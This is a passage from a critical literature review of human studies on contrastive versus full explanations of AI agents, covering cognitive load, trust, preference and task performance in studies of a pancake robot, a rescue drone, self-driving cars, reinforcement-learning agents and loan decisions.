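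The second study supports that explanation. The system learned from the earlier participants' answers, so the 161 new participants could start on the reviews straight away. The selective explanations no longer increased the workload, but they didn't reduce it or save time. On a random selection of reviews, they raised people's accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut how often people agreed with the AI's mistakes from 44.4% to 31.5%.

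The workload did not fall, perhaps partly because the grey words stayed on the screen, where people could still read them. A contrastive answer removes irrelevant factors altogether. People also had to read the review itself, which no explanation shortened.

Winikoff recommends asking users to state a foil, but the first study suggests this may have a drawback, since it takes some effort to say what one expected. For a user who already has a clear alternative in mind, this is probably much less work than criticising ten sets of highlights. In Buçinca's experiment, people who had to choose an exercise before seeing the explanation did not report significantly more mental demand than the others.

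### When an explanation makes the task easier

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) used the full NASA-TLX. They studied Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best settings by trying some, updating a statistical model and choosing what to try next. The 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, to soft-boil various birds' eggs.

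Each participant cooked three eggs with only the system's recommended settings, then three more with an explanation of which settings to adjust. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Participants cooked 29% of their eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. The format of the explanation made no significant difference to the percentage cooked perfectly.

Average ratings, out of 100, changed as follows:

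| Scale | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |

Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the combined raw score did not change significantly. This is odd, because people also felt that they were performing better. The direction of the performance scale may explain it, since a higher number here means better performance. If the combined score simply averaged the scales, the 17-point rise in performance would have cancelled most of the falls in the others.

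The explanations gave people more to read, so the study is evidence that extra information doesn't always add mental load. But it doesn't show that explanations themselves are easy to process. Their advice made the task easier, and the eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The study is also weak evidence about the effect of length, since all three formats gave much the same advice.

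Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found that an explanation can be hard to understand and still be associated with an easier task. Their 288 participants accepted or rejected loan applications, most of them with help from an AI. One group saw counterfactual explanations, each showing three altered versions of the application with the changes highlighted. Buçinca and colleagues point out that contrastive and counterfactual explanations become less distinct when there are only two possible outcomes, as in this loan task.

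People found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than a bar chart showing how much each detail of the application had contributed to the AI's prediction. Yet when the AI's prediction was correct, Cau and Spano found that people who saw counterfactual explanations gave lower ratings of difficulty than people who had no AI help. Because this result came from an additional analysis rather than a test of one of their hypotheses, and the baseline was no AI help, it is not evidence that counterfactual explanations take less effort than other types.

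In one of their planned tests, people also rated decisions as easier when the AI expressed high confidence, and they followed its predictions more often. This suggests another reason for caution, because a task can feel easy when the person has left the thinking to the AI.

### Is there a best length?

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which longer conversations and more information increased cognitive load. But it also describes an experiment that varied the length of explanations written by a language model. People were best at noticing errors in the model's reasoning when the explanation was of medium length. A very short explanation may be easy to read partly because it leaves out the step that contains the mistake.

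The layout of an explanation also affects mental effort. *Less or More* (2025) studied explanations for very small screens and found that people reported less mental load when reading structured explanations than unstructured ones, but no significant difference in load when deciding what to do. Making an explanation easier to read may therefore not help with the harder part of the task, which is making the decision.

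In other studies, the amount of help had little effect on mental effort or mattered less than the type of information. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared five conditions, including no help, a recommendation alone, evidence alone, and both together. Average NASA-TLX scores ranged only from 0.264 with no help to 0.292 with evidence alone, and the differences were not significant. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care. Load increased at one level of detail, which the paper attributes to the type of information added there, because it took more effort to interpret and apply.

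These studies did not compare contrastive explanations with full ones. However, they suggest that cutting a few factors from an already short explanation may not make a noticeable difference, especially if the remaining factor is the hard one to understand.

### Do people like simple explanations?

Psychologists studied people's preference for simple explanations long before they studied explanations from AI. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of stopping exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Tania Lombrozo's 2007 experiments used the illnesses of imaginary aliens so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software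 Explanations*, summarise the result as a preference for explanations that are simple but still cover enough.

This supports contrastive explanations less than it may seem to. Pregnancy explains all three symptoms with one cause, but it is also more likely than three unrelated problems at once. People may prefer it because it is probably true, whether or not it is easier to understand. The coffee agent's shorter answer, by contrast, has fewer factors because it explains less.

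People's preferences can also change when the questions are about the real world. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* describes a 2017 study in which Zemla and colleagues asked, for example, why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. A simple explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt. A more complex one added that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, experiments in natural settings have found that complexity makes explanations more satisfying, and that people prefer an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. People may still prefer a longer explanation even if they find it more tiring.

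*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* comes closest to testing the choice between a full and a contrastive answer. In its experiments, people preferred an explanation that combined several relevant factors to one that gave only the factor that differed. For the barn fire, this would mean mentioning the dry hay as well as the cigarette. The paper argues that people prefer the combination because it is enough to produce the effect, while the single factor is not. Lipton's "sufficiency on the cheap" depends on the listener taking the shared background for granted, but these participants seem to have wanted that background stated.

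## Do people prefer contrastive explanations of an agent, and trust it more?

Even if contrastive explanations are no easier to understand, people might prefer them or trust an agent more for giving them. Winikoff tested both possibilities in an online survey published in 2026. Software produced the explanations with the filtering method for BDI agents, and a person put them into English. Preferences varied by scenario. People who read contrastive explanations trusted the agents more than those who read full ones, but several features of the survey make it hard to tell why.

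### The survey

Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned them to get full explanations, contrastive explanations, or none. Everyone read about two agents, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. Each agent had three scenarios, which described a situation and what the agent did next.

For example, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full explanation first gave two goals, "I want to make pancake mix" and "I want to make pancakes", and then this reason.

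After each scenario, participants who had read an explanation answered nine questions about it. Seven were about its quality, such as whether it was satisfying or seemed complete. The other two were about whether they understood how the agent had made its decision and whether the level of detail was right. All three groups then rated their trust in the agent and said whether it had done what it should. After an agent's third scenario, they also answered six more detailed questions about trust, which Winikoff used to compare the groups.

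At the end, everyone saw both explanations of all six actions and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the full explanation) to 5 (strongly prefer the contrastive one).

Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks, such as a question about whether autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers to the short and long trust questions were too far apart, which left 104 people. The reported averages imply that 34 had read contrastive explanations and 35 had read full ones, so the other 35 had read none.

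### What people preferred

The table shows the length of each explanation and which type people preferred. The numbers in brackets are median ratings.

| Scenario | What the agent did | Factors (full) | Factors (contrastive) | Preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive (4) | 0.0016 |
| 2 | Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive (4) | 0.0001 |
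| 3 | Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full (2) | 0.0036 |
| 4 | Drone moved towards a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full (2) | 0.000009 |
| 5 | Drone gave supplies to a first responder | 7 | 3 | Neither (4) | 0.29 |
| 6 | Drone moved towards the depot | 7 | 2 | Neither (3) | 0.81 |

The ratings in scenario 6 had two peaks, so some people favoured the full explanation and others the contrastive one. The median of 3 therefore does not mean that people were indifferent.

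Length does not explain this pattern. The full explanations in scenarios 5 and 6 were the longest, yet people did not clearly prefer the shorter alternatives. In the first four scenarios, every contrastive explanation had one factor, but people liked two of them and disliked the other two.

The full explanation came first in every pair. This may have influenced the ratings, but it cannot explain why the preference reversed between scenarios.

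### The wrong foil

Winikoff suggests that the explanation in scenario 3 used a foil that participants did not have in mind. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, and the spatula explains why the robot did not do that. The filter removed the fact that the first side was ready, since the pancake would have to be ready for either method. But someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then, instead of letting it cook longer, would want to know that fact. Participants also could not tell what the foil was, because the whole explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula."

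Winikoff offers this account only for scenario 3, but it fits scenario 4 at least as well. The drone had agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery was low, so it headed for a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, it did this "instead of charging the battery" because it was not at the station yet. Most people would probably rather know why it had gone to charge instead of guiding the responder. Only the full explanation mentioned the reason, which was the low battery. This scenario produced the strongest preference in the survey, even though the contrastive explanation stated the foil.

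The foils in the first two scenarios were easier to guess. The obvious alternative to mixing by hand is using a mixer. The explanation for scenario 1, that all the ingredients were at home, suggests a comparison with going out to buy them.

This account is plausible, but Winikoff arrived at it after seeing the results and did not ask participants what alternative they had in mind. A later study could have participants choose the foil first, as Besch and Gerstenberg did, and check whether they like contrastive explanations more when the explanation uses the foil they chose.

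Only the contrastive explanations in scenarios 4 and 5 stated their foil. The other four would have looked like ordinary short explanations to participants. The survey included no short explanations that selected their factors another way, so it cannot show whether the people who preferred the contrastive explanations liked the contrast or just the brevity.

### The missing valuings

The survey's explanations also left out valuings, the type of factor that people had liked most in an earlier study. The six contrastive explanations contained only beliefs, and the six full ones added goals.

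Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. They ranked five explanations built from up to four types of information:

- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was;
- a valuing: the bus was the quickest way home, which the assistant believed mattered most to the user;
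- a desire: the assistant wanted to let the user catch the bus;
- a link: the user needed a ticket to do so.

People most preferred the explanation that combined the beliefs and the valuing. The explanation with all four types and the one with only the valuing tied for second place. The explanations with only beliefs, or with beliefs and the desire, came last. Including the valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that people do not simply prefer short explanations, and that a single factor may not be enough.

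The favourite explanation was not labelled contrastive, but it answers the question a surprised user would probably ask. The missing bicycle explains why the assistant did not choose cycling, and the time saved explains why it did not choose walking. The explanation leaves out the desire and the link, which are less relevant to that choice. The study used only one scenario, so the result may not generalise, but it suggests that contrastive explanations with valuings might have done better in the 2026 survey.

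Only the full explanations mentioned goals, which may also have mattered. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, found that adults were more likely than children to prefer explanations based on a robot's goals over those based on its beliefs, and Winikoff's participants were all adults.

### Quality, understanding and trust

The two groups that read explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail in any scenario. People expressed strong preferences at the end of the survey, but when they rated quality, they had seen only one version of each explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The groups were also small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Some of the quality questions, such as whether an explanation seemed complete, may favour longer explanations, while others may favour shorter ones.

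Trust did differ. The median scores, out of 5, were:

| Agent | Contrastive | No explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

The differences between contrastive and full explanations were significant for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). Each difference was about half a point, the same as answering three of the six trust questions one point higher.

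The paper gives inconsistent medians for full explanations. The passage comparing full with contrastive explanations gives the figures in the table. The passage comparing full explanations with none gives 3.17 for the robot and 3 for the drone, so the two values are apparently swapped in one of the passages. The order of the three groups is the same either way.

People who read contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in scenarios 1 and 2. In scenario 1, their average score was 2.85, compared with 2.34 for people who read full explanations. Winikoff presumably scored "yes" as 3, "unsure" as 2 and "no" as 1. If so, at most 5 of the 34 people in the contrastive group did not answer "yes", compared with at least 12 of the 35 in the full group.

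This is a lot of doubt about a robot doing something as simple as taking ingredients out of a cupboard, and the wording of the full explanation may have been partly responsible. The robot explained that it had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to do so. Better wording could have included the same factors without making the robot sound confused.

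Participants who read contrastive explanations reported better understanding only in scenario 2. The survey did not test what they had understood.

### Which results are reliable?

With six scenarios, some differences will look significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives about 0.0083. All four significant preferences pass this test, but most of the differences between groups do not:

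| Result | Scenario | p-value | Below 0.0083? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reported understanding with contrastive than full | 2 | 0.041 | No |
| More confidence that the agent was right with contrastive than full | 1 | 0.005 | Yes |
| More confidence that the agent was right with contrastive than full | 2 | 0.040 | No |
| Less confidence that the agent was right with full than none | 3 | 0.010 | No |
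| Less confidence that the agent was right with full than none | 4 | 0.012 | No |

Winikoff corrected the last two results for comparing three groups, but not for comparing them in six scenarios. In their earlier survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko used a stricter threshold of 0.005 for a set of ratings because they ran several tests.

The comparison of trust involved only two tests, one for each agent, so the corrected threshold is 0.025. Only the robot result is significant at that threshold. Both results are significant under the Holm method, a less conservative correction that Winikoff used elsewhere in the paper.

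The exclusions are a more serious problem for the trust results, because Winikoff removed 27 people based on their answers about trust. Inconsistent answers can come from carelessness, but an explanation could also cause them. Someone might trust the robot in two scenarios, read a strange explanation in the third, and then give it a low score overall. If full explanations had this effect more often than contrastive ones, the exclusions would have changed the measured difference in trust between them. The groups ended up almost equal in size, so the rule probably did not remove many more people from one than from another, but it may have removed different kinds of people. Repeating the analysis with all 131 people who passed the attention checks would show how much the exclusions affected the results.

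Chance differences between the groups could also have affected the results. People who generally trusted technology also tended to trust the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38). Men's median trust in the drone was half a point higher than women's, the same as the difference between the contrastive and full groups. Random assignment should balance these characteristics on average, but may not in groups of about 35, and the tests of trust did not adjust for them.

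### A mistake in the full explanations

In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone's task is to deliver supplies to a first responder. But in the survey's appendix, both full explanations give its task as guiding the responder, which was its task in scenario 4. The contrastive explanations do not contain this mistake because they do not mention the task.

If participants saw the wording in the appendix, the mistake may have made the full explanations less convincing. Participants rated their overall trust in the drone right after scenario 6, so the mistake could account for part of the difference in trust. It cannot account for the difference in trust in the pancake robot, because participants had already rated that robot.

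The mistake should also have made people prefer the contrastive explanations in these two scenarios, but they showed no clear preference for them. Some participants may not have noticed the mistake, or may have valued the extra information anyway.

### Did cognitive load cause the difference?

The survey did not measure load, so it cannot show whether this was why contrastive explanations led to more trust. The closest question was whether an explanation had too little, too much or about the right amount of detail, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

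Several other causes could explain the results equally well. The full explanations contained clumsy phrases, obvious goals and, for the drone, the wrong task. Any of these flaws might make a person trust an agent less, even if they didn't find its explanations tiring to read. A study could separate these causes by comparing a contrastive explanation with an equally well-written full one and with a short one that had no contrast.

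### Were explanations better than nothing?

Winikoff expected both types of explanation to increase trust and confidence, but neither did so significantly. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read full explanations were less confident than people who had no explanations that the agent had done what it should. The contrastive group did not differ significantly from the group with no explanations.

The paper's discussion goes further, saying that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. Median trust was lower with full explanations, but Winikoff's test found no significant difference. The two significant results concerned whether the agent had acted correctly, and neither remains significant after correcting for the six scenarios.

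It is therefore unclear whether contrastive explanations increased trust in the agents at all. The median trust score with contrastive explanations was only 0.17 higher than with no explanation, equivalent to one extra point on one of the six questions. Contrastive explanations may only have avoided whatever was wrong with the full explanations.

The design also makes this comparison difficult. Before saying whether the agent was right, people with explanations answered nine questions about them, such as whether they were satisfying and complete. People without explanations skipped these questions. Judging an explanation may make people more critical of the agent. This cannot be the only cause of the lower confidence, since the contrastive group answered the same questions without becoming significantly less confident, but it could have added to the effect of a poor explanation.

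Winikoff speculates that explanations may reduce trust when they are too long or complex, but the full explanation in scenario 3 was neither. Participants had just read two of its four simple factors in the scenario description, and the other two were that the robot wanted to cook pancakes and that it wanted to make pancakes. By Grice's maxims, an explanation that mostly repeats what people already know is bad even when it is short.

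### When children ignored the robot's advice

Winikoff compares these results with an earlier study in which explanations seemed to make people less likely to follow a system's advice. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) tested explanations on children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used an app with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months.

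Kaptein's thesis describes the study in detail. The app showed each child a list of four activities, such as a quiz or a video, and the robot recommended the first one. Sometimes it explained the recommendation with a learning goal ("I want you to learn..."), sometimes it put the same kind of goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you..."), and sometimes it gave no explanation. All the children alternated between these three versions, and followed the robot's recommendation at these rates:

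| Explanation | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Goal | 7% |
| Goal in emotional terms | 11% |

The type of explanation had a significant effect overall (p = 0.037), but neither type differed significantly from no explanation after a correction for multiple tests. In an additional test, Kaptein grouped the two types together and found that children followed 9% of explained recommendations, compared with 23% of unexplained ones (p = 0.011). Although 48 children took part, the statistics imply that this comparison included only 15. Explanations had no significant effect on how many quiz questions children answered or how many extra tips they requested.

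Kaptein suggests three possible reasons for the result:

- The children did not read the longer messages, so they chose activities more randomly.
- They did read them, but thought that they already knew what the activity would teach them.
- The explanations made them stubborn.

The first reason does not fit the numbers very well. A child choosing at random among the four activities would pick the recommended one 25% of the time, which is close to the rate without explanations and well above the rates with them. But children could also close the list without choosing anything, and the rate would fall if they did this more often when the messages were longer.

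If the second reason is right, the explanations may have been useful. A child who already knows how to recognise low blood sugar might benefit more from another activity, and the explanation gave them a reason to choose one. Following less advice is therefore not always a bad result, and it does not necessarily mean the children trusted the robot less.

The study tested neither contrastive nor full explanations, so it does not show that contrastive ones are better. An activity could serve many learning goals, and the app mentioned one of them at random. This kept the explanation short, but the goal might have applied equally well to the other three activities on the list. A contrastive explanation would have given the robot's reason for recommending this activity over the others, for example that the child had recently got a related quiz question wrong.

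### Does the agent deserve more trust?

Explanations that increase trust may encourage people to use a reliable agent when it can help, but may also encourage them to follow bad advice from an unreliable one. Winikoff describes the aim as appropriate trust, and counts higher trust as a benefit because the agents in the survey were trustworthy.

But an explanation that made every agent seem more trustworthy would have produced the same results. A study would need to include agents that make mistakes, and check whether people trust them less when they are wrong, to distinguish better judgement from reassurance. Lai and colleagues did something similar with film reviews and found that selective explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

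Participants had no way of knowing that the mistake in the drone's full explanations was an error in the survey. Taken at face value, it meant that a drone carrying supplies had mixed up its tasks, which would be a good reason to trust it less. The contrastive explanations showed no sign of the problem, so the people who read them didn't have that reason to distrust the drone.

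## Do the results hold for vehicles, learned policies and automated decisions?

Winikoff's participants read about two imaginary agents with explicit goals and plans. Other researchers have tested contrastive explanations of self-driving cars, of agents that learn from rewards, and of programs that make decisions about people. Their results are as mixed as Winikoff's. Contrastive explanations sometimes helped people answer questions about an agent, but people often rated other kinds of explanation higher.

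### Who broke the rules?

Winikoff cites a 2021 driving experiment as evidence for contrastive explanations. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues concluded from it in *Towards Accountability* that such explanations can improve accountability, and that the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions. Omeiza gives a fuller account in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

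The 101 participants, all living in the UK, looked at sequences of pictures showing a self-driving car in traffic, and imagined that they were its passengers. Each sequence had captions explaining what the car did. The researchers wrote the captions from templates, and each participant saw only one of four types. If another car pulled out of a side road, for example, the captions might be:

| Type | Caption (adapted from the templates) | People |
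|---|---|---|
| Why | We stopped because a car pulled out without giving way. | 27 |
| Why not | We can't continue because a car pulled out in front of us. Cars on the side road must give way. | 24 |
| What if | If we continue, we will hit the other car. | 24 |
| What | We are stopping. | 26 |

Participants then took a 30-question quiz about pictures without captions. Ten questions asked who had or had not broken the rules of the road, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene. The cars drove on the right and the road signs were new, so British drivers could not rely much on experience. Participants also rated how good the explanations were, for instance how satisfying and how complete. The average results were:

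| Type | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group did significantly better on the quiz than the "what if" and "what" groups, but Omeiza reports no significant difference between "why not" and "why" on the quiz as a whole. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), a later review, says that "why not" explanations had the most positive effect on understanding. This is true of the averages, but the review doesn't mention that the overall difference between "why not" and "why" was not significant.

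The "why not" group did beat the "why" group on the questions about who broke the rules (p = 0.007) and on predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04). Winikoff describes the first result as being about collisions and near misses, but Omeiza's figure covers all ten questions about who broke the rules. When Omeiza divided the quiz by type of scene, the "why not" group did significantly better than the "why" group only in emergencies, where an ambulance or similar vehicle had right of way.

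It is hard to say how much of this was due to the contrast. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template required an emphatic statement of the road rule, while the "why" template required only a mention of the offence. The "why not" captions for collisions also had to explain why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted in time. These captions were probably longer than the plain ones, and people who have just read a rule should be better at noticing who breaks it. But the extra rules may not account for the whole difference, because the "why not" captions had their clearest advantage for emergencies, where both templates required the circumstances and a justification.

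People who read the counterfactual "what if" captions scored almost five points lower than people who read the "why not" captions, which is a good practical reason to distinguish the two. Someone who learns that the car would have hit something if it had continued still doesn't know which driver should have given way.

The group with the best quiz scores did not give the highest ratings. The "why" group rated its explanations higher than the "why not" group rated its own (p = 0.048). No participant saw both types, so the ratings do not show a direct preference for one over the other.

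The type of explanation also had no significant effect on trust. Participants answered eight questions about self-driving cars before and after the experiment, and their trust mostly fell. The change had almost no correlation with their quiz scores (0.04). Their comments suggest that trust fell partly because some scenes showed the car in a collision. One participant accepted that the car had mostly followed the rules but expected a self-driving car to avoid more crashes. A clear explanation of a crash may give people good reasons not to trust the car.

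### Explaining a car by its purpose

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* may seem to count against contrastive explanations, because people rated explanations by purpose above counterfactual ones. In this experiment, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and wrote explanations of what a blue car did. They knew where the car was going. For each animation, they answered three prompts that matter here:

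- *Purpose:* say why the car, in heading for its goal, acted as it did "over different actions".
- *Mechanism:* explain how the scene had influenced the car to take these actions.
- *Counterfactual:* describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated the 986 resulting explanations, with each person rating 13 for a single scene. They rated answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt (by an estimated 0.09 and 0.10).

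The purpose prompt, though, is a contrastive question about why the car did one thing "over different actions", and the writer decides which actions those are. The counterfactual prompt isn't about the car's reasons. The result is therefore evidence that people prefer hearing why a car acted as it did to hearing how the scene could have been different. This result is easy to misread because the raters' instructions used "contrastive" for counterfactual explanations.

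The result also does not show that a foil improves an explanation, because the mechanism prompt had no foil and its answers did just as well. In addition, 73% of the answers mixed at least two of the types.

The best predictor of an explanation's rating was how much it seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was true whichever prompt the writer had answered, and whether or not the writer believed that the car was driving itself. But the raters, unlike the writers, did not know where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned its goal could tell them something new. Hilton's participants also found a goal less informative once they knew it. Passengers who entered the destination themselves might therefore be less interested in explanations that mention it.

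Longer explanations got higher ratings, and so did explanations that seemed to mention more causes. This is some evidence against the view that people like contrastive explanations because they are short. However, the quality score averaged ratings of whether an explanation was satisfying, seemed complete and had enough detail, and longer texts naturally tend to do better on the last two. People who took more care probably wrote explanations that were both longer and better, so adding words to a bad explanation might not help. Counterfactual explanations were the longest on average, at about 25 words, but got the lowest ratings.

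The raters also judged whether each explanation let them tell when to trust the car and when not to. This measure is closer to appropriate trust than a rating of how much they trusted the car. Explanations about the car's goals again did best, but the choice of prompt made very little difference.

Counterfactual explanations did better in an experiment by Celar and Byrne, which the paper describes, with a program that decided whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People were more satisfied when they read that someone would have been under the limit after three units than when they read that five units had put the person over it. The paper suggests that people think of a self-driving car as having intentions, but not a program that applies such a simple rule. Another reason may be that the alcohol counterfactual gives an amount that would have been legal, which the other explanation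 doesn't, whereas "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" adds little for someone who has just watched the car stop for them.

### Watching what the agent would have done

An agent that learns from rewards may have no list of goals to show people, so they have to work out what it values. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested whether a contrast helps people do this. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway. All three got rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but the amounts differed between agents. One got 8 points for keeping right, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed.

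The COViz method starts from a moment when the agent has to choose an action. It simulates the agent's preferred action and, separately, its second-best action, then lets the agent drive as it normally would for a few more steps. A video shows both outcomes together, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been had it taken the second-best action.

Amitai and colleagues compared these videos with reward decomposition, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, which they presented as a bar for each type of reward the agent expected. Participants saw four moments from each agent's driving and then judged which of two rewards it cared about more. In the first experiment, each of the 115 participants saw one type of explanation throughout. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types, each with a different agent. They gave the right answer this often:

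| What people saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's driving, with no explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The video and bars together were significantly better than either alone, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. It makes sense that the video was not enough, because if a car moves into the right-hand lane when it could have sped up, a viewer can't tell whether its goal was to be in that lane or just to change lanes. The bars distinguish these possibilities, but they don't show what the car does as a result.

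According to the paper's description, the bars shown on their own covered only the action the agent chose, while the combined version had bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video. Testing this would require a group that saw both sets of bars and no video.

People's preferences did not match their scores. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the COViz video first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". Amitai and colleagues suspect that it overloaded people, but they did not measure mental effort. The combination was also always shown last in this experiment, so people may have been tired by then. Satisfaction ratings did not match performance either. They did not differ significantly between types of explanation, and in the first experiment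 the people who had no explanation gave the highest average rating but got the fewest answers right.

COViz also depends on choosing moments when the second-best action leads somewhere different. A car can often undo one unusual move straight away, so the two halves of the video look almost the same. In a further experiment, Amitai and colleagues chose moments that were typical of the agent's driving. For the less informative of these moments, only the combination helped people do better than guessing.

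In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) call essentially the same method "contrastive highlights". They also found, in experiments with 90 and 50 people, that combining it with reward bars worked better than either alone. The researchers, design and numbers of participants are so similar that this is probably an earlier report of the same experiments, and it should not count as independent confirmation.

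Contrastive highlights compare two options open to one agent, whereas an earlier method, DISAGREEMENTS, compares two agents. It finds situations in which the agents would act differently and shows both results side by side. Amitai and Amir used it in their 2022 study of people choosing between two agents.

### Explaining a refused loan

Programs that make decisions about people raise a different problem, since the person asking for an explanation may want to change the result. In 2022 the researchers behind *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* surveyed 698 people in the United States. Each participant read about one decision and ranked six explanations of it. For a refused loan, they were of these types:

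- *Complete:* all the factors behind the refusal.
- *Counterfactual:* what would have led to approval, such as having a job with a higher income.
- *Contrast with another person:* how the applicant differs from someone who got a loan.
- *Contrast with the past:* how the applicant's situation differs from an earlier time when the result was the opposite.
- *Brief similar case:* a few factors shared with someone else who was refused.
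- *Thorough similar case:* all the factors shared with someone else who was refused.

The two contrastive types compare cases that both happened, so they answer what Miller calls bi-factual questions.

Across all the decisions, people ranked the complete explanation highest on every measure: whether it was detailed enough, understandable, useful and trustworthy, and whether they preferred it overall. There were three exceptions:

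| Decision | What people favoured |
|---|---|
| Refusal of a loan | Counterfactual explanations and contrasts with another person |
| Prediction of a late arrival by a driving app | Contrasts with the past, about as much as complete explanations |
| Diagnosis of a high risk of heart trouble | Contrasts with another person, about as much as complete explanations |

The other decisions were a reassuring diagnosis and two film recommendations, one welcome and one not. (The paper's discussion says that contrastive explanations were less effective for urgent decisions and for outcomes that people either win or lose. This is the reverse of its own results for the late arrival and the loan.)

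The result for the loan fits Weber and Van Bouwel's point that people who want to change something need a cause they can alter. A complete list of factors includes some that an applicant cannot change, such as age. Some participants liked the counterfactual and contrastive explanations because these identified the main problem to fix.

The ratings of mental effort are some of the best evidence that short explanations are easier to take in. Participants found it harder to tell important from unimportant information in the complete explanations than in any of the four short types. Counterfactual explanations, which had the least information, did especially well on this measure. Yet participants also said the complete explanations helped them most to understand the decision. They seem to have thought the extra effort was worth it.

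However, one of the four short types, the brief similar case, has no contrast and was also easier to sort through than the complete explanation, so the advantage probably came from brevity. People still ranked the similar case last on every measure of value.

Some people objected to the comparison itself. Of the 77 participants who commented on comparisons, 13 did not want any, and another 14 did not want the program to compare them with other people. Those 14 tended to prefer counterfactual explanations, which compare people only with a different version of themselves. Comparing a refused applicant with a successful one may seem unfair or intrusive, whereas comparing two routes to the shop is unlikely to offend anyone.

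Participants gave all of these ratings while imagining themselves in someone else's position. The survey did not test whether they understood the decisions, so it can't show whether the complete explanations improved their understanding more or only seemed to.

### Results by outcome

The table below groups these findings and the main ones from earlier experiments by what the researchers measured. It leaves out *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, which did not compare contrastive explanations with another type.

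| Outcome | Contrastive better | No clear difference | Contrastive worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or rated quality | Winikoff (two scenarios); *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (loan); Amitai and colleagues (video ranked first) | Winikoff (two scenarios) | Winikoff (two scenarios); Omeiza; *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (overall) |
| Reported understanding | Winikoff (one scenario) | Winikoff (five scenarios) | *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (overall) |
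| Trust | Winikoff | Omeiza | *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (overall) |
| Accountability | Omeiza | | |
| Task performance | Omeiza (predicting actions); Buçinca and colleagues (later decisions) | Omeiza (whole quiz); Amitai and colleagues (video or bars alone) | Narayanan and colleagues (slower in two of four comparisons) |

Contrastive explanations did better on measures of people's performance than on people's ratings. In two of the experiments, the explanations that led to the most correct answers were not the ones people rated or ranked highest. A developer who chose an explanation by asking users which they liked could easily choose one that leads to fewer correct answers.

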